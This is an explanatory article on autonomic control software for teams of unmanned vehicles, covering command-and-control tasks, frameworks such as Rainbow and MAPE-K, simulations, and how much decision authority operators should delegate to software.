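# Autonomic controllers for teams of unmanned vehicles, and the decisions that still need human oversight

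## What a commander does and what an autonomic controller is

An autonomic controller is software that monitors a team of unmanned vehicles, compares the state of the mission with the commander's goals and limits, and then corrects the plan or warns a person. US Navy researchers set out the idea in 2012. The team may consist of air, ground or sea vehicles, which work on one mission and carry out basic tasks without step-by-step control. The commander has authority over the mission, sets its goals and answers for it. The operator supervises the vehicles from the control station and may also be the commander.

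A simulated base-defence mission illustrates the work. Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017), in *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)*, describe a control station from which one operator managed a dozen simulated vehicles guarding a base. In one trial, the operator had four aircraft, four ground vehicles and four boats, some of them armed. When a chat message reported an unidentified watercraft, the operator had to pull one or more vehicles off patrol to investigate. At the same time, the operator had a standing order to photograph all four sides of a building at set intervals, had to send an aircraft to scout ahead of a ground vehicle, and had to tell the commander how long it would take to put on a show of force at one of the gates.

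The operator could do all this without steering any vehicle. Most of the time the operator called plays, which are named, ready-made team tasks that software turns into detailed plans, and a colleague interpreted the camera pictures. The operator still had to decide which event mattered most, which vehicle the patrol could spare, what had gone unwatched since that vehicle left, and whether the building inspection was overdue. This work involves very little piloting and is much closer to what commanders did with crewed ships and aircraft long before unmanned vehicles existed.

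### Command, control and the six tasks

The Navy researchers built on a description of a commander's work by Vice Admiral R. F. Willard, who wrote *Rediscovering the Art of Command & Control* (2002) for the U.S. Naval Institute while in charge of the US Seventh Fleet. Willard complained that the American military had come to confuse command and control with the computers and radios it buys for the purpose. Command is authority, which doctrine assigns to a person. Control is "guiding the operation," for example by sending uncommitted forces to exploit an enemy's mistake. Exerting control requires some command, but a commander can exert very little control. Willard thought this was generally better, because every intervention takes time and may break the continuity of the plan.

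A commander should therefore intervene only with better insight into what the situation requires than the subordinate's actions show. This is a demanding test, because the two usually share a good deal of tactical information and the commander needs something new to add. Intervening often means alerting the subordinate to a problem and asking what they intend to do, then overriding them or ordering something else only if necessary. The commander still has to keep up with the situation, because otherwise they have no basis for intervening.

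Willard then lists six ways in which a well-informed commander can help:

- *Maintain alignment.* The commander makes sure that every decision during the operation, and every request for resources, still serves the mission statement and the commander's intent, meaning the operation's purpose, sequence, priorities and desired end state.
- *Provide situational awareness.* The commander keeps assessing whether friendly forces are where the plan puts them, whether the enemy is where the plan expects, and whether everyone is following the plan and its procedures. The yardstick is the common operational picture, an agreed frame of reference that should survive the loss of any particular computer system.
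- *Advance the plan.* The commander checks progress against the timeline. Plans rarely run without deviation, and the commander on the scene has to adjust them. The senior commander is responsible for seeing that each adjustment still moves the operation towards its end state.
- *Comply with procedure.* The commander oversees obedience to standing procedures and special instructions, so that forces do not fire on their own side or waste effort. Lange, Verbancsics and colleagues (2013), in *Trust in Sparse Supervisory Control*, who applied the six tasks to unmanned teams, added collateral damage to the mistakes that this task should prevent.
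- *Counter the enemy.* Every plan rests on assumptions about what the enemy will probably do. When reconnaissance contradicts them, the commander changes the plan, and quickly. Willard thought this perhaps the most important goal of all.
- *Adjust apportionment.* Ships, aircraft, airspace, communications and time all have to go round, and losses or new priorities can force a fresh division. Time is the resource that commanders redistribute most often.

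Alignment is the only one of the six tasks with a fairly fixed reference point, because the mission statement and the intent should not change much during an operation. The facts behind the other five change constantly, and a naval commander may have to track them for air defence, a strike and an amphibious landing at the same time.

Willard had in mind human subordinates, each with a staff and a command centre. His scheme is harder to apply to an unmanned team in at least one respect. Lange and colleagues point out that commanders and ships' crews share a language and training, which helps a commander to trust a crew. A commander and a neural network have no such common background. It is harder to establish that a commander has "better insight than the subordinate" when the subordinate is a route-planning program whose reasons are obscure. The rule also suggests where a controller might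 be useful, because software at the base that combines reports from all twelve vehicles could hold information that neither the single vehicle nor the busy operator has.

### Supervising instead of steering

Engineers call the base operator's job supervisory control, which means setting goals for automated systems, monitoring them and stepping in when needed, instead of steering them. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) divides the control of a single unmanned aircraft into nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft in stable flight. The navigation loop around it gets the aircraft to its waypoints on time and keeps it out of threat areas and no-fly zones. The outermost loop is mission and payload management, where someone interprets the sensor data and decides what to do about it. An intermittent check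 on the health of the aircraft's systems runs alongside these loops.

Problems in an inner loop affect the loops outside it. A person who has to fly an aircraft by hand has little attention left for its route and even less for its mission. Cummings and colleagues trace many crashes of the Predator drone to operators who attended to the wrong loop or had too much to attend to. One person can therefore supervise several vehicles only if software takes over routine flying and navigation.

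The US Department of Defense has wanted this change for years. *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems* (Cook and Smallman, 2013) describes the intended move from an operator who runs one vehicle on one mission, watching the vehicle and its sensors, to a manager of many vehicles and several missions who watches goals and progress. Lange and colleagues go further and treat supervising highly autonomous teams as virtually the same as command and control. Civil practice in the United States is far more conservative. One person still may not fly more than one small unmanned aircraft at a time without a waiver, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical operations.

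Supervision comes in two basic arrangements. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person's approval before it acts. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The human-factors literature calls roughly the same arrangements management by consent and management by exception. Usage varies a little. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (Mahdavi Hezavehi, 2025), an overview of software that adjusts itself while running, counts a person as in the loop when that person does part of the controlling work, even if that part is not approval.

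If the system waits for consent, the operator faces a queue of approvals that grows with the number of vehicles. If it acts unless someone objects, the queue is shorter, but the operator is more prone to automation bias, the tendency to go along with an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence. A designer can use both arrangements in the same system. For example, the base operator could be on the loop for patrol routes and in the loop for anything involving a weapon.

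### The autonomic cycle

In March 2001 Paul Horn, then IBM's head of research, borrowed the word "autonomic" for computing from the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heart rate and body temperature without conscious attention. IBM's manifesto *Autonomic Computing*, published that October, described a problem created by the industry's own success. Business systems had grown to tens of millions of lines of code, and IBM feared that even skilled administrators would soon be unable to install, tune and repair them. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) proposed systems that would configure, optimise, repair and protect themselves according to high-level objectives from people.

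The design separates a managed element, which does the useful work, from an autonomic manager, which looks after it. The managed element can be a printer, a database or a whole business. Telford (2004), in *The Autonomic Computing Architecture*, a set of IBM slides, describes four parts of the manager. The monitoring part collects details from the managed element and organises them into situations that need analysis. The analysing part determines whether anything has to change. If so, the planning part creates or selects a plan, and the executing part carries it out. All four parts use shared knowledge, including policies that people have written. One simple example from Telford is a policy to restart an application on a certain type of server if the application has stopped when it should be running.

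At the base, one turn of the cycle might begin when an aircraft leaves the flight line to look at a boat. The controller collects position, fuel and sensor reports and detects that no vehicle now covers the flight line. It checks this against a constraint, a limit it must keep, which here is a minimum level of sensor coverage. It then generates ways to restore coverage, such as diverting a ground vehicle or recalling the aircraft, and ranks them with a utility function, a formula that scores possible outcomes. Finally, it sends the new task to a vehicle or, if a person must make the decision, asks the operator to choose.

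The controller needs the shared model to estimate what each option would lead to, and it cannot rank the options without that estimate. *Research Challenges of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart, 2005) lists models that map possible actions to probable outcomes among the things such systems need. The models have to keep adjusting to new observations, and the software has to replan whenever a plan goes wrong. Kephart also describes what is in effect Willard's problem of apportionment, with bandwidth in place of aircraft. A database must answer a certain number of queries per minute and also complete a full backup every 24 hours. One part of the manager calculates that the queries need 25% more bandwidth, while another determines that the backup must start at once with high priority. These demands may or may not conflict, and even detecting a conflict is hard because the two parts express them in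 different terms.

Researchers still use the cycle. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025), a review of the field, sorts recent work with language models and other generative AI by the same steps. Researchers have also applied the cycle to unmanned vehicles. Mahdavi Hezavehi cites an underwater vehicle whose controller had to keep measurement accuracy above a threshold while using as little energy on sensing as possible, and small aircraft whose software chose between stabilising the flight, loitering and landing on the spot. The same overview finds that most methods for choosing an adaptation count only the expected benefit, some also count the cost of making the change, and very few consider risk. Leaving out risk may be tolerable for a server, but it is a serious omission for a team that carries weapons.

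### What sets the controller apart

An autopilot works in the innermost loop and holds an aircraft to a course and altitude. A vehicle's own autonomy lets it carry out a whole task, finding a route around the no-fly zones, searching the area and coming home when fuel runs low. Both deal with one vehicle and its current task. The autonomic controller sits above them and manages the whole team in relation to the mission. For example, the aircraft that flies off to inspect the boat may do its own job perfectly and still leave the flight line open.

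NASA engineers Rouff, Hinchey and colleagues drew a related distinction between autonomy and autonomicity in *Autonomicity of NASA Missions* (2005). In their terms, an autonomous spacecraft achieves its goals without human intervention, and an autonomic one also keeps itself able to do so, for example by entering sleep mode during a solar flare. In a swarm, autonomic behaviour includes moving another spacecraft into the place of a lost one, which is close to what the controller would do at the base.

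*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that can select and engage targets by itself after activation. An autonomic controller that only rearranges patrols does not meet this definition, but one whose corrections to the plan include choosing a target would.

### Orders and law

When vehicles carry weapons, complying with procedure includes complying with rules of engagement, the orders that state when and how force may be used. These orders are specific to an operation and are often stricter than the law. The law of armed conflict applies regardless of the orders, and three of its rules bear directly on attacks. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected incidental harm to civilians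 would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions in attack require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it proves unlawful.

American policy places these duties on people, even if a controller might help them comply. When the U.S. Department of Defense announced its revised directive on autonomy in weapons in 2023, it required those who authorise, direct or operate such systems to follow the law of war and the applicable rules of engagement.

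### Where the views divide

Few people would object to software that holds an aircraft level or steers it around a no-fly zone. The dispute is about the outermost loop, where Cummings and colleagues wrote in 2007 that decisions require judgement and experience that automation in general could not supply. The Navy proposal of 2012 would extend automation to that loop. There is some logic to this, since all six of Willard's tasks involve comparing what is happening with what somebody intended, which the autonomic cycle does. But the tasks also involve deciding what to do about a mismatch, and that decision may depend on what the commander would have wanted in a case nobody foresaw.

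Another, more practical objection is Cook and Smallman's warning that software monitoring other software is one more system for the operator to monitor. Kephart and Chess expected people to hand over work gradually, first letting the software gather information, then taking its advice, and only later trusting it with lower-level decisions. A commander could stop at any of those stages, and at a different one for each task. For each of the six tasks, then, the question is whether a commander can hand it to software and, if so, whether the software should advise, act once a person approves, or act until a person stops it.

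## The case for automating the commander's control tasks

In *Command and Control of Teams of Autonomous Systems* (2012), Lange, Verbancsics and colleagues proposed that software should help with all six tasks. They had begun to model unmanned teams in Rainbow, a Carnegie Mellon University framework that engineers had so far used to keep web services and video calls running. They expected Rainbow to assist "with the same set of six tasks, only faster," while people continued to set the goals.

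### Human speed and limited attention

A commander works at human speed and can handle only so much complex information, while a large team may need many decisions in quick succession. Lange and colleagues conclude that commanders have to work at a higher level of abstraction as the team grows. The vehicles, or software between them and the commander, then have to make more of the decisions.

In the base-defence mission, an operator who is reading a chat message may not notice for some time that the flight line is uncovered. Software that recalculates coverage on every cycle would detect the gap on the next cycle, and would check the twelfth vehicle as thoroughly as the first. This check requires little judgement because it only compares a number with a threshold. The operator can then decide how much fuel a higher level of detection is worth and leave the individual moves to the software.

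Adding a person does not always improve an automated decision, either. Lange and colleagues cite a study of psychological diagnosis by Leli and Filskov, in which automated systems working alone consistently outperformed clinicians, but accuracy fell when clinicians used the systems as an aid. Lange and colleagues cautiously concluded that the interaction between software and operator may matter more than the engineering of the software, though the finding could also be taken as a reason to remove the person.

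Their proposal also requires that a commander be able to recognise the team's behaviour as correct. This is hard when vehicles learn their own tactics. The researchers more or less had to guess why the vehicles in their own patrol experiment moved as they did. One remedy they describe is FALCONET, a training method in which software first imitates a human and then improves through practice. When its developers skipped the imitation, the software scored well but drove backwards or slammed the controls from side to side. A commander watching this could not easily tell whether the vehicle was malfunctioning or had found a clever solution.

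### How Rainbow works

Garlan, Cheng and colleagues (2004), in *Rainbow*, designed the framework to sit outside the system it controls, so that engineers could add it to existing software and reuse most of it elsewhere. One of their examples is a web service in which several groups of servers answer requests from clients. The cycle runs as follows:

1. Probes in the running system take raw measurements, such as the load on a server or the bandwidth of a connection.
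2. Gauges combine these readings into more useful quantities, such as the response time a client experiences, and enter them in a model.
3. The architecture model represents the whole system as a graph, with clients and servers as nodes and the connections between them as lines. A model manager keeps it up to date.
4. A constraint evaluator periodically checks the model against set limits. In the web service, each client's response time must stay below a maximum.
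5. If a check fails, an adaptation engine chooses what to do from strategies that people have written. The strategy for slow responses first looks at the load on the client's server group and adds a server if the load is too high. If the load is acceptable but the connection is poor, it moves the client to a better group.
6. Effectors make the change on the real machines, after a translation layer has turned the names in the model into actual addresses and commands.

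Engineers write the model in Acme, a language for describing the structure of software systems, and the strategies in another language, Stitch. A Stitch tactic is a small change with a condition for using it and an expected effect. A strategy arranges tactics in a branching sequence. Lange and colleagues liked this grouping because it lets a controller escape a local maximum, an arrangement that no single move improves although a better one exists. The grouping also gives programmers a place to record what experienced people do in familiar situations.

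Garlan and colleagues tested the web service on 11 machines and five routers, and required that clients wait less than two seconds. Once the network became overloaded, the delay fell back below two seconds only with Rainbow. However, the system took several seconds to detect a problem and several more to fix it. In two trials with a videoconferencing system, an adaptation took about 2.1 and 2.7 seconds in total. They concluded that their approach works best for repairs to a whole system and for longer-term trends.

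Delays of this size rule out some uses. *Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry* (2026) describes conventional versions of the autonomic cycle as unsuitable for robot control loops that run 20 to 50 times per second, so Rainbow could not keep an aircraft stable. It does not need to, because rearranging patrols is work for the outermost loop, where a vehicle may need minutes to reach its new position and a few seconds of computing hardly matter. Lange and colleagues promise faster noticing and deciding, which does not make the vehicles fly faster.

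### The six tasks in Rainbow

Apportionment is the easiest of the six tasks to translate, because Rainbow's existing strategies already distributed resources. A vehicle takes the place of a server, and decisions about using it have to account for fuel and physical risk. Situational awareness comes from the probes and gauges, which now measure the physical world as well, often through the vehicles' own sensors. Rainbow advances the plan by continually comparing these readings with it and making changes when the team is falling short of its goals.

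Programmers would handle compliance with procedure by writing the rules into the Stitch tactics. Lange and colleagues also intended to link procedures to the vehicles' learned behaviour. They would maintain alignment by expressing the mission's goals and the commander's intent as utility functions, which Rainbow would use to choose among the available tactics. Coverage, fuel use and the number of vehicles could each contribute to the total score, and somebody has to choose their weights.

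Countering the enemy is the least convincing part of the mapping. If the enemy's actions threaten the goal, Rainbow is supposed to compare tactics by their likelihood of success. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that its evaluation would have to be robust enough to estimate how each change will affect the operation. Garlan and colleagues could use queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to work out what slows down a web service, but no comparable theory predicts what an opponent will do after watching the patrols for a week.

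The mapping also leaves out Willard's step of asking subordinates what they intend to do before overriding them. Rainbow's basic cycle goes straight from a failed check to choosing and executing a strategy, without querying the vehicle or the operator. An engineer could add a request for approval, but without one the operator is on the loop.

### The coverage simulation

Lange and colleagues tried Rainbow on a small simulated problem. The area is a flat square with sides of length 1, and no vehicle is active at the start. Each vehicle that Rainbow activates appears in the corner at (0, 0) with a full tank. It moves 0.01 per time step and has a sensor that reaches 0.1 in every direction. Rainbow must raise a measure called the probability of detection to 0.8.

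The strategy, called BruteDetection, is simple. Whenever the measure is too low, Rainbow checks whether any vehicles' sensor coverage overlaps. If so, it moves vehicles to reduce the overlap. If there is no overlap and the measure is still too low, it activates a randomly chosen idle vehicle. The team reached the required level by step 150, although the strategy does not specify where the vehicles should end up.

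The measure must be the fraction of horizontal and vertical paths across the square that the sensors cover, because in the simulation it starts low and Rainbow adds vehicles to raise it. The chapter mistakenly defines it as the fraction of paths with no sensor coverage, which someone could follow undetected. By that definition, an empty square would score 1, and the team would meet the requirement before any vehicle moved.

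On this reading, a short calculation that is not in the chapter shows how hard the task was. A sensor with a radius of 0.1 covers a band 0.2 wide, so one vehicle can intercept at most 0.2 of the vertical paths and 0.2 of the horizontal ones. Suppose four vehicles stand along the diagonal at (0.1, 0.1), (0.3, 0.3), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.7). Their bands touch without overlapping, which gives:

4 × 0.2 = 0.8 of the vertical paths, and 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 of the horizontal paths.

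Three vehicles could cover no more than 0.6, so four is the minimum. Four vehicles could also stand along the other diagonal, from (0.1, 0.7) to (0.7, 0.1), and none would have to travel further than 0.71 from the starting corner. If all four set off at once, they would need 71 steps. Rainbow's 150 steps are about twice this rough standard, which is respectable for a rule that activates vehicles one at a time.

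A score of 0.8 also means less protection than it seems to, because the measure counts only people who cross in a straight line parallel to one of the sides. The four sensor circles cover only about 13% of the square's area. Neighbouring vehicles on the diagonal are 0.28 apart and their sensors reach 0.1 each, which leaves a gap of 0.08 between the circles. An intruder who crosses at an angle can walk through it.

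No person took part in the simulation, and nobody timed an operator on the same problem, so it does not test the claim that software would be faster. The simulation also had no enemy or weapons. Lange and colleagues left for later work the effects of someone changing the goals and constraints during a run, and of vehicles breaking down, running out of fuel or being lost to an attack. Vehicles were unlikely to run out of fuel in this test anyway, because if the default rate in the Acme model applies to each step, a vehicle would have used at most 1.5% of its tank by step 150.

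The result shows that Rainbow can treat vehicles much as it treats servers. This supports the mapping for apportionment and for the simpler part of situational awareness. Evidence for the other tasks has to come from later designs.

### Threats and lost vehicles

Carnegie Mellon researchers later built a simulation that included the danger missing from the 2012 test. *DARTSim*, by Moreno, Kinneer and colleagues, describes a drone team that flies a set route over ground where the locations of targets and threats are unknown. The team detects more targets at low altitude but is also easier to destroy. For a team in loose formation at altitude *a*, directly over a threat with range *r*, the chance of destruction is (*r* − *a*)/*r*, or zero if the team is above the threat's range. At an altitude of half the range, the chance is 0.5. Electronic countermeasures would reduce it to 0.125 but would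 also cut the chance of detecting a target to a quarter.

The mission succeeds only if the team survives and detects at least half the targets. A controller that always puts survival first may fly too high to find enough of them. Moreno and colleagues argue that some objectives of this kind cannot be combined into a single utility score, because nobody can say how many targets a lost team is worth when the number of targets is unknown. This is a serious problem for the 2012 plan to turn the commander's intent into utility functions.

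A change of altitude also takes one time step to take effect, so a controller that waits until the team is over a threat acts too late. Carnegie Mellon's project page on *self adaptation* describes a controller that explores how the environment could develop over the next few steps and selects the policy with the best expected result. However, DARTSim treats the whole team as one unit, so it cannot show how a controller would redistribute the work after the team loses one aircraft.

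*Adaptive Self-Management of Teams of Autonomous Vehicles*, by Asmare, Gopalan and colleagues, organised aircraft into self-managing teams with at least one commander. The teams had to cope with broken communications and the permanent loss of aircraft. The most complete recent example is *MATE-BT*, by Lee, Gi and colleagues (2026) in South Korea. In its simulated rescue mission, some robots carry victims to safety while others put out fires. One robot acts as leader, decides when to begin the next phase and assigns tasks. The others divide up the individual victims and fires among themselves. If the leader goes silent for 2.5 seconds, the next robot in a fixed order takes over.

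Lee and colleagues ran the simulated mission ten times without failures and ten times in each of two scenarios in which a firefighting robot and then the leader broke down. The team finished every run without an operator, although the average duration rose from 253 seconds without failures to 324 and 367 seconds in the two failure scenarios. The handover took about 2.4 seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting for the time limit to expire. Four real wheeled robots then completed the mission indoors, also after losing their leader.

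The same experiments give some support to the argument from speed. With 30 robots and 120 fires, the system responded to a change in about 0.13 seconds, while a planner that rebuilt the entire plan each time needed about 2.8 seconds. The robots stood still during this comparison, so the times cover only computation.

In Willard's terms, the software adjusts apportionment and advances the plan through its phases, but it does not reassess the plan itself. The designer writes the mission policy by hand, and the system treats it as valid until the mission ends. If the two halves of a team lose contact, the team may have two leaders until the connection returns, which makes authority unclear.

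In other recent work, software changes how the vehicles behave. In *Failure-Aware Multi-Robot Coordination for Resilient and Adaptive Target Tracking* (2025), robots follow targets through areas where attacks disrupt their sensors and communications. A robot that permanently loses contact gives up its target and circles the danger zone, and the others can infer from its movement where the danger lies. *Multi-Objective Adaptation After Deployment* (2026) argues for robots that learn a model of their surroundings during a mission and use it to re-evaluate their policies. It is not yet known whether a team stays coordinated when each robot adjusts its policy separately.

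The European project RoboSAPIENS has added a component to the cycle that verifies whether a planned adaptation meets all safety requirements (*Search-based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels*, 2025). Rainbow had a simpler version in 2004, which treated a change as valid only if the system still satisfied its constraints afterwards. Both checks are limited by the quality of the requirements that people have written down.

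### People inside the cycle

Engineers often call the autonomic cycle MAPE-K, for monitor, analyse, plan, execute and knowledge. In *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming*, Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) observed that the main goal of such feedback systems is to remove people from the loop, and they redesigned the cycle to include them. Their example is a drone that can drop a flotation device to someone in the water. In the two usual arrangements, a person either orders the delivery or can cancel one that the drone has begun. In what they call teaming, the person and the drone share information and decide together. For example, the person may know that a rescue boat is about to arrive and that the falling device would get in its way.

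Human-machine teaming changes every part of the control cycle. People contribute observations that the sensors cannot make, such as the colour of a missing person's sweater, and the software explains why it has changed something. The software also monitors the operator. In Cleland-Huang, Chambers and colleagues (2024), *Human-Machine Teaming with small Unmanned Aerial Systems in a MAPE-K Environment*, the system estimates an operator's workload from the number of drones in the air, recent alerts, and the operator's response time. Alerts count for more if they are urgent and for less as they age. If the workload score passes a limit, the drones could stop asking the operator for decisions and only report what they are doing.

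The paper's example gives each drone four points and suggests a limit of 60, so fifteen drones would reach the limit before the first alert arrived. The numbers are illustrative, and Cleland-Huang and colleagues had not yet validated the score in studies with people. Still, the principle is an odd one for a commander to accept, because the software would gain authority when the operator is least able to supervise it. The alternative is a drone that waits indefinitely for an overloaded person, and in a rescue that delay could lead to a death.

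The same paper gives a procedure for a drone that is unsure whether it has seen a victim. The drone asks the operator, waits for a set time and, if nobody answers, makes the decision itself. In a search, the worst result is probably that the drone follows the wrong person for a while. The same rule would let an armed team use force without approval if nobody answered in time.

Shared control has its own dangers. Cleland-Huang and colleagues lost one of their aircraft when a low-battery warning appeared during manual flight. The pilot switched to hover mode to land at once, but the autopilot began its programmed return to base and climbed. The pilot overrode it but then had to land from a much greater height, and the motors failed on the way down. Both responses to the warning were sensible, but the researchers think the aircraft would probably have landed safely if the pilot and autopilot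 had not worked against each other.

Language models have since extended the cycle to situations without a prewritten strategy. *Human-LLM Synergy in Context-Aware Adaptive Architecture for Scalable Drone Swarm Operation* (2025) proposes a language model that monitors a drone swarm, chooses between centralised and more distributed control, and advises an operator who sets the objectives. *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) goes further with CAIRN, which uses a language model to interpret objects that searching drones find. A backpack at the start of a trail may be an excellent clue in the search for a hiker but irrelevant in the search for a child.

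CAIRN assigns a probability to each of five search strategies and uses these probabilities to decide when the drones need permission. In one example, searching the region around the missing person's last known position has a probability of 0.65, and searching the waterways has 0.12. The drones may then carry out the regional search autonomously, but they need a person's approval to switch to another strategy. If several strategies are about equally likely, the drones may switch among them as long as they inform the operator.

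When a drone finds a strong clue, such as the missing child's red hat in a lake, the update rule multiplies the probability of the waterways search by 1.8 and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. With the figures above, the waterways search rises from 0.12 to about 0.20, while the regional search falls from 0.65 to 0.59 and remains dominant, so a person has to approve the change. In a similar simulated search with seven drones, an operator confirmed the switch after a drone found the hat, and the drones then found the child on the shore.

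Other limits apply regardless of the probabilities. The drones investigate a clue autonomously only if the likely benefit justifies the resources used. Separate language-model advisers check each plan for safety, ethical and legal problems, and the operator decides if they cannot agree. No plan may break the fixed limits on altitude, distance and battery reserve. These precautions are justified because language models can be inconsistent. When the researchers asked one twice whether a blue bicycle was relevant to the search for a cyclist on a red one, it answered yes once and no once.

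CAIRN also raises doubts about the argument that automation is faster. Each stage took 30 to 45 seconds with GPT-4o, the language model the researchers used in 2025. Five reasoning stages would take two and a half to nearly four minutes, and an operator looking at a photograph of a red hat might well be quicker. Newer models may reduce the delay. But the speed advantage that Lange and colleagues claimed in 2012 is clearest when software compares measurements with limits, and much less certain when it has to interpret what a new discovery means for the mission.

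## The case for delegation under agreed limits

A commander can accept that software checks measurements against limits faster than people do but still not want it to run the mission. Advocates of delegation want the operator to choose what the team does and decide in advance what the software may do alone. They argue that this keeps decisions with the operator and lets everyone see who is doing what.

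Delegation differs from adaptive automation, which Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) describe as technology that changes its behaviour to meet its users' changing needs, often without explicit instructions. Rainbow would be adaptive in this sense. With delegation, every change starts from an operator's instruction, although the operator may have given it the day before.

Research on automation gives this view some support. Automating a task usually reduces people's awareness of what is going on, but the trade-off tends to be better when software gathers and analyses information than when it makes the decision. People can also improve a planner's results. In one experiment, software divided up work among vehicles that had to search for, track and neutralise targets. People who guided the software improved the team's performance by up to 50%, though they made no significant difference to tasks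 that needed fast, exact calculation. Leli and Filskov found the reverse with clinicians, so the value of human help probably depends a lot on the task.

In practice, operators also often reject automation. Rowe, Spriggs and colleagues (2018), in *Fusion Framework*, attribute this to operators' inability to follow the software's reasoning, redirect it when it meets a situation it can't handle, or predict what it will do when the stakes are high. Delegation is partly an attempt to address these complaints.

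### From a call to a moving aircraft

Miller (2002) proposed controlling unmanned combat aircraft by calling plays from a playbook, as in American football. The playbook is based on a shared model that both the people and the software use to represent possible tasks and goals. Before a mission, a planner can use the model to work out a play in great detail. During the flight, the operator only has to call the play, but can still restrict the methods the software uses.

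IMPACT, the control station in the base-defence mission, works this way. To watch a building from the air, the operator right-clicks on it and picks air surveillance from a ring of icons, which shows only the plays that make sense at that spot. One program then recommends an aircraft based on travel time, fuel use and conditions. Another finds the quickest route that avoids the no-fly zones. The map shows the proposed route as a dashed line.

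At this point the operator can accept the plan or change it. If they know that visibility is poor, which the software may not, they might ask for a different sensor or aircraft. They can also change details such as the pattern the aircraft flies once it arrives. When the operator clicks a checkmark to approve the play, the dashed line becomes solid and the aircraft leaves its patrol. An autonomic monitor then warns the operator if the aircraft is going to be late.

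Operators who want more control can build a play from scratch or steer a vehicle by hand. Usually, though, the operator decides that the building needs watching and the software works out nearly everything else. *Meaningful guidance of unmanned aerial vehicles in dynamic environments*, which also treats tasks as the common language between a pilot and unmanned aircraft, cautions that a pilot may not remain in meaningful control once decisions move into algorithms that nobody can interpret. A route on a map is easy to check, but it is harder to see why the software chose one aircraft over another. The second version of IMPACT added displays of the reasons behind its plans.

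### How well IMPACT worked

IMPACT's developers tested it with people twice. The first experiment was mainly meant to find faults, and used six vehicles, 13 plays and no other control station for comparison. Seven volunteers from a US Air Force base took part, three who had flown unmanned aircraft and four from the security forces, and six finished. Each had a 20-minute mission and called about five plays, using a mouse, a touchscreen or speech. Nobody completed a play correctly by touch. The speech system got about 22% of the words wrong, even when operators stuck to phrases it was supposed to recognise.

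The second experiment is more informative. Eight people with military experience, most of whom had piloted unmanned aircraft, used IMPACT to control 12 vehicles with 25 plays. They also used a baseline station, which was state of the art at the time but had no play-based controls. Each person completed four one-hour trials, with one simpler and one more complex mission on each station. With IMPACT, they performed better on several measures and needed significantly fewer mouse clicks to carry out plays. They also rated it more usable. Draper and colleagues judged the approach effective.

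Eight people is a small sample, although having everyone use both stations helps. A bigger limitation is that the experiment compared two complete stations. Besides plays, IMPACT had a vehicle recommender, new map menus and a list of pending tasks, and any of these could account for some of the improvement. The baseline also gave operators less help from automation. The result is good evidence that plays and their supporting software work better than an older way of working. It doesn't show whether an operator with plays would do better than a controller that rearranges the patrols by itself, which is the point on which the two views differ.

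The eight operators called 388 plays in 16 hours on IMPACT, or about one every two and a half minutes, which gives some idea of how much decision-making this approach requires. They called 385 with the mouse, three by speech and none by touch. Two of the operators who used speech did not confirm the plan straight away, perhaps because they forgot. They called other plays and closed the first plan much later, which pushed the average completion time for spoken calls above 14 minutes. Any system that waits for approval can have such delays, even when the person has no objection to the plan.

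Speech did prove useful for asking questions. When the commander wanted to know how soon a vehicle could reach a gate, operators mostly asked the software by voice, despite the recognition errors. This modestly supports delegation, since an operator who can get a quick answer from the software has less reason to let it make the decision.

### Two queues of work

An operator uses plays to direct the vehicles, but also has to keep track of other work, such as the commander's questions and the next building inspection. Navy researchers working on IMPACT designed a task manager to help with this. It scans chat messages for patterns that indicate a new task. For example, a message about an unidentified watercraft creates a task with a checklist of steps, and some steps have a button that opens the right play.

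The display uses a model that splits each task into alternative methods and each method into subtasks, which can have methods of their own. In a hypothetical example, the operator could identify a boat by sending an aircraft with a camera or by sending a patrol boat to hail it. The subtasks of the camera method might be choosing an aircraft, sending it and interpreting the picture. Software could do the first two and a person the third. The model also allows for methods that only a person, or only software, can carry out.

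When a new task arises, the software first decides who should do it and how. It can consider the operator's workload, how well they have done similar tasks before, the mission's goals and what the operator has authorised. It then puts the task in either the operator's queue or its own. The operator sees both queues and can move tasks between them, change the order or add a task that the software missed.

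The designers expected the list to help even if the software did none of the tasks, because people who are busy or interrupted forget what they meant to do next. The second queue also exposes some of the software's mistakes. If the software wrongly classifies the operator as overloaded and starts taking over tasks, those tasks appear in its queue and the operator can take them back. Selecting one of the software's tasks could also bring up the information needed to do it, which would let the operator supervise on the loop.

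A later version of the task manager had a proper trial with 24 people, who each defended the base with either a human or a software teammate, half with each. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface for Unmanned Vehicle Tasks* (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022) reports that participants gave it 4.46 out of 5 for putting tasks in a sensible order and 4.42 for making the next steps clear. But they complained that they couldn't see at a glance who had which task, because they had to check whether the circle around each icon was solid or dotted. They also wanted to see progress without opening every task, and a clearer link between a task and the plays they had called for it.

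These complaints matter because the argument for delegation depends partly on visibility, and people found the information slow to use even though it was on the screen. Frost and colleagues redesigned the display with separate columns for the operator's own tasks, shared tasks and each teammate's tasks. They gave each task and its plays the same colour, and added a bar showing which subtasks were complete. They left testing of the redesign to future research.

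### Trading risk for attention

A person or software still has to decide when a task should change queues. The Navy researchers proposed balancing risk against attention. If everyone had plenty of time, each task would go to the person or software that could do it with the least risk. But a somewhat riskier choice can be worth accepting if it frees up the attention of an operator who is short of time.

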